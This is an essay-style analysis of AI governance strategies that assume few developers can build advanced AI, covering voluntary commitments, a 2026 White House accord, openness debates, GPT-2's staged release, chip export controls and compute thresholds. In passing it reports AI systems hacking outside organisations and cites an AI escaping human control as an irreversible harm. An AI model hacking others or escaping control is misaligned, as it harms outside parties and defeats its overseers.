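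A company's safety framework makes its own models safer however many other developers there are, but whether the company can keep the framework depends on its close rivals. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If others did the same, one careless company near the frontier could lead all of them to weaken their rules. The leaders would have much less reason to respond to a careless company two years behind them.

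Governments tried to get more companies to make such promises. Fifteen American companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments in 2023, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to test models before release and protect them from theft. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more capable than the best of mid-2023, so a signatory that only matched GPT-4 a year later had no extra duties under them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu in China and Mistral in France, promised to publish their own safety frameworks.

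### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has far fewer signatories. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after months in which AI systems had hacked outside organisations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the results.

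Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the Trump AI accord, according to reports summarised in Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). The text is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its controls are meant to cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop AI systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". It has no penalties or dates. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

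*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines announced in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges are still voluntary.

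The six companies that signed the accord are all among those twelve developers, and they are the only American ones still competing. The accord leaves out the French, Saudi and Chinese developers in the group, as well as DeepSeek. It therefore relies on the assumption that only a few projects in the United States could build advanced AI.

This may be enough for its modest purpose. Finding a fault in one company's controls is useful no matter who else is building AI. But the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and some were already taking several of the steps. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the danger would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu,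 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### A limit on the models themselves

Two months after the accord, Altman and Brockman proposed a more ambitious agreement, in which the leading laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, is on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better.

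Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. He also thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory could formally comply and still pull ahead, because a model can improve greatly with almost no change in text prediction, as Claude Sonnet did.

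With a better measure, the proposal could work with any number of developers below the limit, but not with many above it. If the leaders stop at a limit and the nearest company outside the agreement is six months behind, they have about six months to improve their safeguards before that company passes them. If they can safely raise the limit in that time, they may stay ahead indefinitely. If the safeguards take two years, they will have to break the agreement or lose the lead.

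The limit also has to cover nearly all the leading laboratories to help much. In Gan's model, a limit removed most of the risk when the laboratories shared it, but much less when only one adopted it.

### When every company has to comply

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also applies to promises. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others.

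| Developers | All keep the promise | At most one breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 6 | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |

For twenty developers to do as well as three, each would have to be about 99.2 per cent reliable. Real companies don't decide independently. If their promises depend on what other companies do, as those in OpenAI's framework partly do, the first breach may lead to several more. The middle column would then stay the same, but the figures in the last column would be much worse.

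The middle column applies when a single breach can do irreversible harm whatever the other companies do. The usual example is an AI that escapes human control. Another is a freely downloadable model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, because nobody can recall the copies.

Only the leading companies need to comply when the harm comes from whoever is ahead, or when the leaders' systems can protect people from weaker ones. If two front-runners agree not to cut corners, both face less pressure to do so, even if fifty companies far behind promise nothing. Rules that depend on market share also need only the leaders to comply. If the most popular chatbots refuse to help with fraud, swindlers can still use an obscure one, but fewer people will come across such help by chance. Only companies that earn a windfall have to comply with the Windfall Clause.

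Pre-release testing falls in between. It's useful at each company that does it, but a particular capability stays unreleased only if everyone who has it holds it back.

### Dangerous capabilities at the leaders first

Supporters of all these strategies can answer that the number of developers hardly matters if the most dangerous capabilities appear first at a few companies. These companies have the auditors, frameworks and staff that funders and governments have spent years getting to know. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Anthropic had built a model it did not plan to release to the general public. Such a decision can keep a capability out of circulation for a while without any agreement among twenty companies.

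This defence is convincing within limits. It follows from the performance effect, in which the richest developers keep reaching new capabilities first. It would fail if an outsider found a much cheaper way to build AGI, as Byrnes expects, or if the first disaster happened inside one of the leading companies.

The objection is that it only delays the problem. Outsiders caught up with both GPT-3 and o1 in under two years. In the earlier illustration of falling prices, the number of organisations able to afford AGI rose from five to 30 after one year and 180 after two. If each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous system, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent at first, 21 per cent after one year and about 1 in 10,000 after two.

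A lead of a year or two helps more against some dangers than others. If a leading company's model can find flaws in widely used software, the company can warn the people who maintain it, and many of them will fix the flaws before outsiders have a similar model. Governments could also use the time to prepare vaccines and better detection for a new virus, but that takes longer than a software update and needs funding.

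Governments could also use the time to replace promises with law. The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers voluntary action by companies an easy choice but expects the world will also need some government measures "that bind everyone". An American law would bind the six signatories and any new American developer, but Mistral, Aramco and the Chinese companies could continue much as before unless their own governments passed something similar.

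## Strategies that relied on secrecy and control of chips

An agreement among a few leading companies helps only while everyone else is well behind them. Two other strategies also start from a small number of leading developers and try to keep everyone else behind. Developers can withhold discoveries that would help others catch up, and governments can restrict the chips that training requires.

### The dispute over open research

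OpenAI began with the opposite plan. In an interview about its launch in December 2015, Altman said that anything the laboratory developed would be available to everyone. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, which Musk soon received by email. It opens with a fictional history in which some wealthy people in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, because uranium is scarce. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but a small mistake while building it sets it off. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

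Alexander thought the race that mattered was between a careful developer, who tests an AI for years if necessary, and a careless one, who only wants to finish first. The careless developer has less work to do, so the careful one needs a head start. If the careful developer publishes what it knows, the careless one can download the plans and use them before the testing is finished, and the most careless person in the world then decides how fast AI advances.

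He worried much less about a monopoly. If AI improved slowly, governments could break up a company that became too strong, or competitors might overtake it, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft. If AI improved so fast that its owner could overpower a government before anyone reacted, this would be a fast takeoff, the case in which publishing is most dangerous. This is a good argument about the two extremes, but it barely covers a company that stays moderately ahead for years and slowly gains influence over the government.

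Sutskever accepted much of the criticism. In an email in January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

Others defended openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also asked how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, a careless individual who downloads the plans can't do much with them. The careless developer in Alexander's argument owns a supercomputer, so the argument is strongest if such machines are common. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness too, since many people feared that secrecy would concentrate the power to create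 AGI.

The most thorough treatment was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in a policy journal in 2017. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some things and not others. Sharing safety techniques and being candid about goals seemed good to him on almost any view. He was more doubtful about sharing code and scientific ideas, because if all developers have the same methods, they differ only in data and computing power, and the race gets closer.

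In a close race, the leading developer could fall behind if it paused for safety work or used a safety method that made its AI run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead could do either for a while without losing its lead. Hoffman applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, whose published results could help create rivals to DeepMind that cared less about safety.

Bostrom also described the advantages of openness. It makes a small group less likely to capture the future, which was the founders' main concern. It may also bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters a lot to people already alive, nearly 1 per cent of whom die each year. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. Developers who build on the same published code may copy the same flaw, and AIs that hold one another in check would not necessarily act in humans' interests.

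Openness also affects how large the winning project is likely to be. Suppose advanced AI needs five more ideas, and a big laboratory finds ideas ten times as fast as a small one. If both keep everything secret, each has to find all five itself, and the small laboratory finishes first about once in 1,750 races. If both publish immediately, whoever finds the fifth idea wins, and the small laboratory's chance rises to 1 in 11. Secrecy therefore favours a few large projects when ideas are the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is hardware, whoever has the most chips keeps the advantage even when every idea is published.

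### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, and it feared that the answers might also help people build such an AI.

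MIRI worried because it could not tell in advance whether it would discover something like interval arithmetic or something like probability theory. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers any faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine learning that can.

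MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers had noticed they were avoiding whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. MIRI thought outsiders would lose little, because its theories were still too rough to help them much.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, getting outside criticism and showing donors what they were paying for would all be harder. A long delay in publishing would also make it more likely that someone else would find the same thing independently. By 2018, MIRI thought it could accept these drawbacks because money had become less of a problem.

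Secrecy of this kind can keep an idea scarce only if nobody else is close to having it. That may have been true of MIRI's ideas, but because they were so far from the mainstream, keeping them secret had little effect on how many projects could build AGI. The big laboratories were making rapid progress with deep learning, which MIRI did not control. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed, so nobody can say whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading. The policy would have mattered more if AGI had depended on one deep insight, as in Yudkowsky's basement story, and if takeoff had been fast enough for a short delay to decide the winner.

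### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019, ten months after predicting in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The company released a small version but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this decision to the risk that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

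OpenAI knew that some researchers could build a copy, but it hoped to limit "the initial set of organizations" that might publish one and to gain time for discussion of the risks. In May it moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the intervals left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

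| Month in 2019 | Version OpenAI released | What others had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Two American research groups had announced a similar model, Grover, and kept its large versions private |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Two students had published their own full-size copy, and others had released larger models |

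The August count comes from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which reports conversations with the groups concerned. None of them had published a full-size copy by then, so OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. Days later, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students adapted Grover's code and got similar results to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that OpenAI's delay depended on the mistaken assumption that the model was hard to copy.

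Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. In his own account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains at length about Google's confusing documentation and error messages, which suggests that much of the difficulty was practical rather than scientific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind about the release after talking to OpenAI and others. Such persuasion works only while there are few people to persuade and all of them agree.

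The nine months were of some use. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that people rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the version released in August. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI published *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the model's text, but considered the detector too inaccurate to rely on alone.

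Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 had been "a misplaced worry", although it had led the company to its strategy of releasing stronger models step by step so that society could adapt. He was right about GPT-2, since by then Andrej Karpathy had matched its performance for $73 in about three hours, as he described in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, and no disaster had followed. But the release of a harmless model is weak evidence about whether to withhold a dangerous one. GPT-2 is better evidence about how long withholding works, because OpenAI's decision to withhold it kept full-size copies from the public for about six months.

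OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters secret and sold access to the model, so it could watch how customers used GPT-3 and cut off anyone who misused it. This control lasts only while the parameters stay secret. The parameters of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked during a staged release in 2022, 12 days after the company first offered access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

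OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that the advances behind GPT-2 were too basic to control without slowing down AI research as a whole. Secrecy can extend a laboratory's existing lead, as the leaders' unpublished methods do today. But it can't stop other researchers from finding the same methods, so it is useful mainly to someone who expects a fast takeoff.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

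A government that wants to limit who can build AI will find it much easier to control hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points to four properties that make this possible.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even without cooling, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and its data centre needs permits and a large power supply. Chips, unlike ideas, are also excludable, meaning that whoever has them can stop others from using them. Anyone can copy a published method for almost nothing. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

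Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, which they can't do with talent. Very few companies supply advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues thought rules on how people use AI would not be enough to prevent the worst dangers, because running a copy of a finished model might take only a few dozen chips. Someone who stole a model could run it unnoticed, so governments would have to act before or during training. The paper lists possible measures without endorsing them, since its nineteen authors disagreed about which were desirable. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large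 training runs, or have manufacturers limit the connections between chips so that nobody could combine them into a big cluster. Several parties might also have to approve a large run before it started.

Controlling chips has practical limits. Some data centres may be hard to find because they are underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. The owner would have to report that, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. Developers may also learn to train across many small sites. Sastry and colleagues also warned that control over computing could itself concentrate power, which OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid.

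The approach works only if few projects can build AGI because it takes far more chips than most organisations can get. Byrnes doubts that it takes that many.

### Export controls and Chinese developers

The United States has used this concentration against China since October 2022 by requiring companies to get a licence to sell China any chip above certain technical limits. The original rules covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 for AI purposes but exchanges data at less than half the speed. It could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, when the US government extended the rules to cover it. The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting the machines that make advanced chips.

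DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. To cope with the chips' slow connections, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. The controls made training more difficult but didn't prevent it. But DeepSeek got its chips through a gap in the rules, so V3 is weak evidence of what Chinese companies can do when the rules work as intended.

American policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, then allowed them again in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government.

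Chinese developers say the chip shortage has held them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing. A month later Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Companies that are behind have a reason to blame their chips, but these accounts are specific and agree with one another.

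The effect on capability looks smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese companies bought many chips before the rules tightened, rented others abroad, and could learn from American models' output. They were also behind in 2022, before the controls could have had any effect.

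Smuggling makes the effect still harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. If both figures are about right, smuggling was a major source of supply. But Nvidia sells chips by the million, so the two sources together left Chinese developers with far fewer chips than their American rivals.

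Export controls can create a shortage that the market would not have produced, because Chinese companies had the money to buy as many chips as they wanted. The controls could do this only because a few companies in friendly countries already made the chips and the chipmaking machines. A shortage also gives China a strong reason to build its own industry, which would eventually end American control of the supply. The controls do not reduce the number of American developers. They fit the few-controllers version of the assumption best, since they give one government and its allies a say in who gets the hardware. For someone who expects a fast takeoff, even a seven-month lead might be enough. If takeoff is slow, the controls have to last for many years, through changes of government and continual pressure from companies that want to sell.

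### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Regulators use a legal threshold on training compute to identify the models they should worry about without barring anyone from the field, so that thousands of smaller developers can carry on as before.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them |
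| American executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Report safety tests to the government (revoked in January 2025) |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The figure also corresponds to a quantity of hardware. A 100-day run on H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed needs about 2,900 chips to reach 10^25 operations and 29,000 to reach 10^26. The servers would draw roughly 4 and 37 megawatts respectively, based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues. An outsider might well notice the larger cluster, but the smaller one would be easy to overlook among ordinary data centres.

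These thresholds made sense in 2023 but have since become less reliable. The lower one now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier, yet it missed DeepSeek's V3. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations will take less than 10^25 after about 15 months, which would put the new model below both the European and Californian thresholds.

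According to Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models, some of the best models now fall below the higher threshold even when they are new. The figures include the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, which California's law also counts. The law is meant for the most capable models, but it doesn't automatically apply to several of them.

Lawmakers can adjust a compute threshold. The European Commission, for example, can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it for other reasons, such as having many business users. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, most of them far from the frontier. A threshold is simple to run only while the dangerous models are also the few largest ones, so it depends on the assumption that only a few projects can build advanced AI. It can't make that assumption true or keep it true.

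One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed special duties for any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development. SB 53 already goes partly in this direction, since its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A spending rule would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained its models, but not a small company that matched one of those models a year or two later on a much smaller budget.
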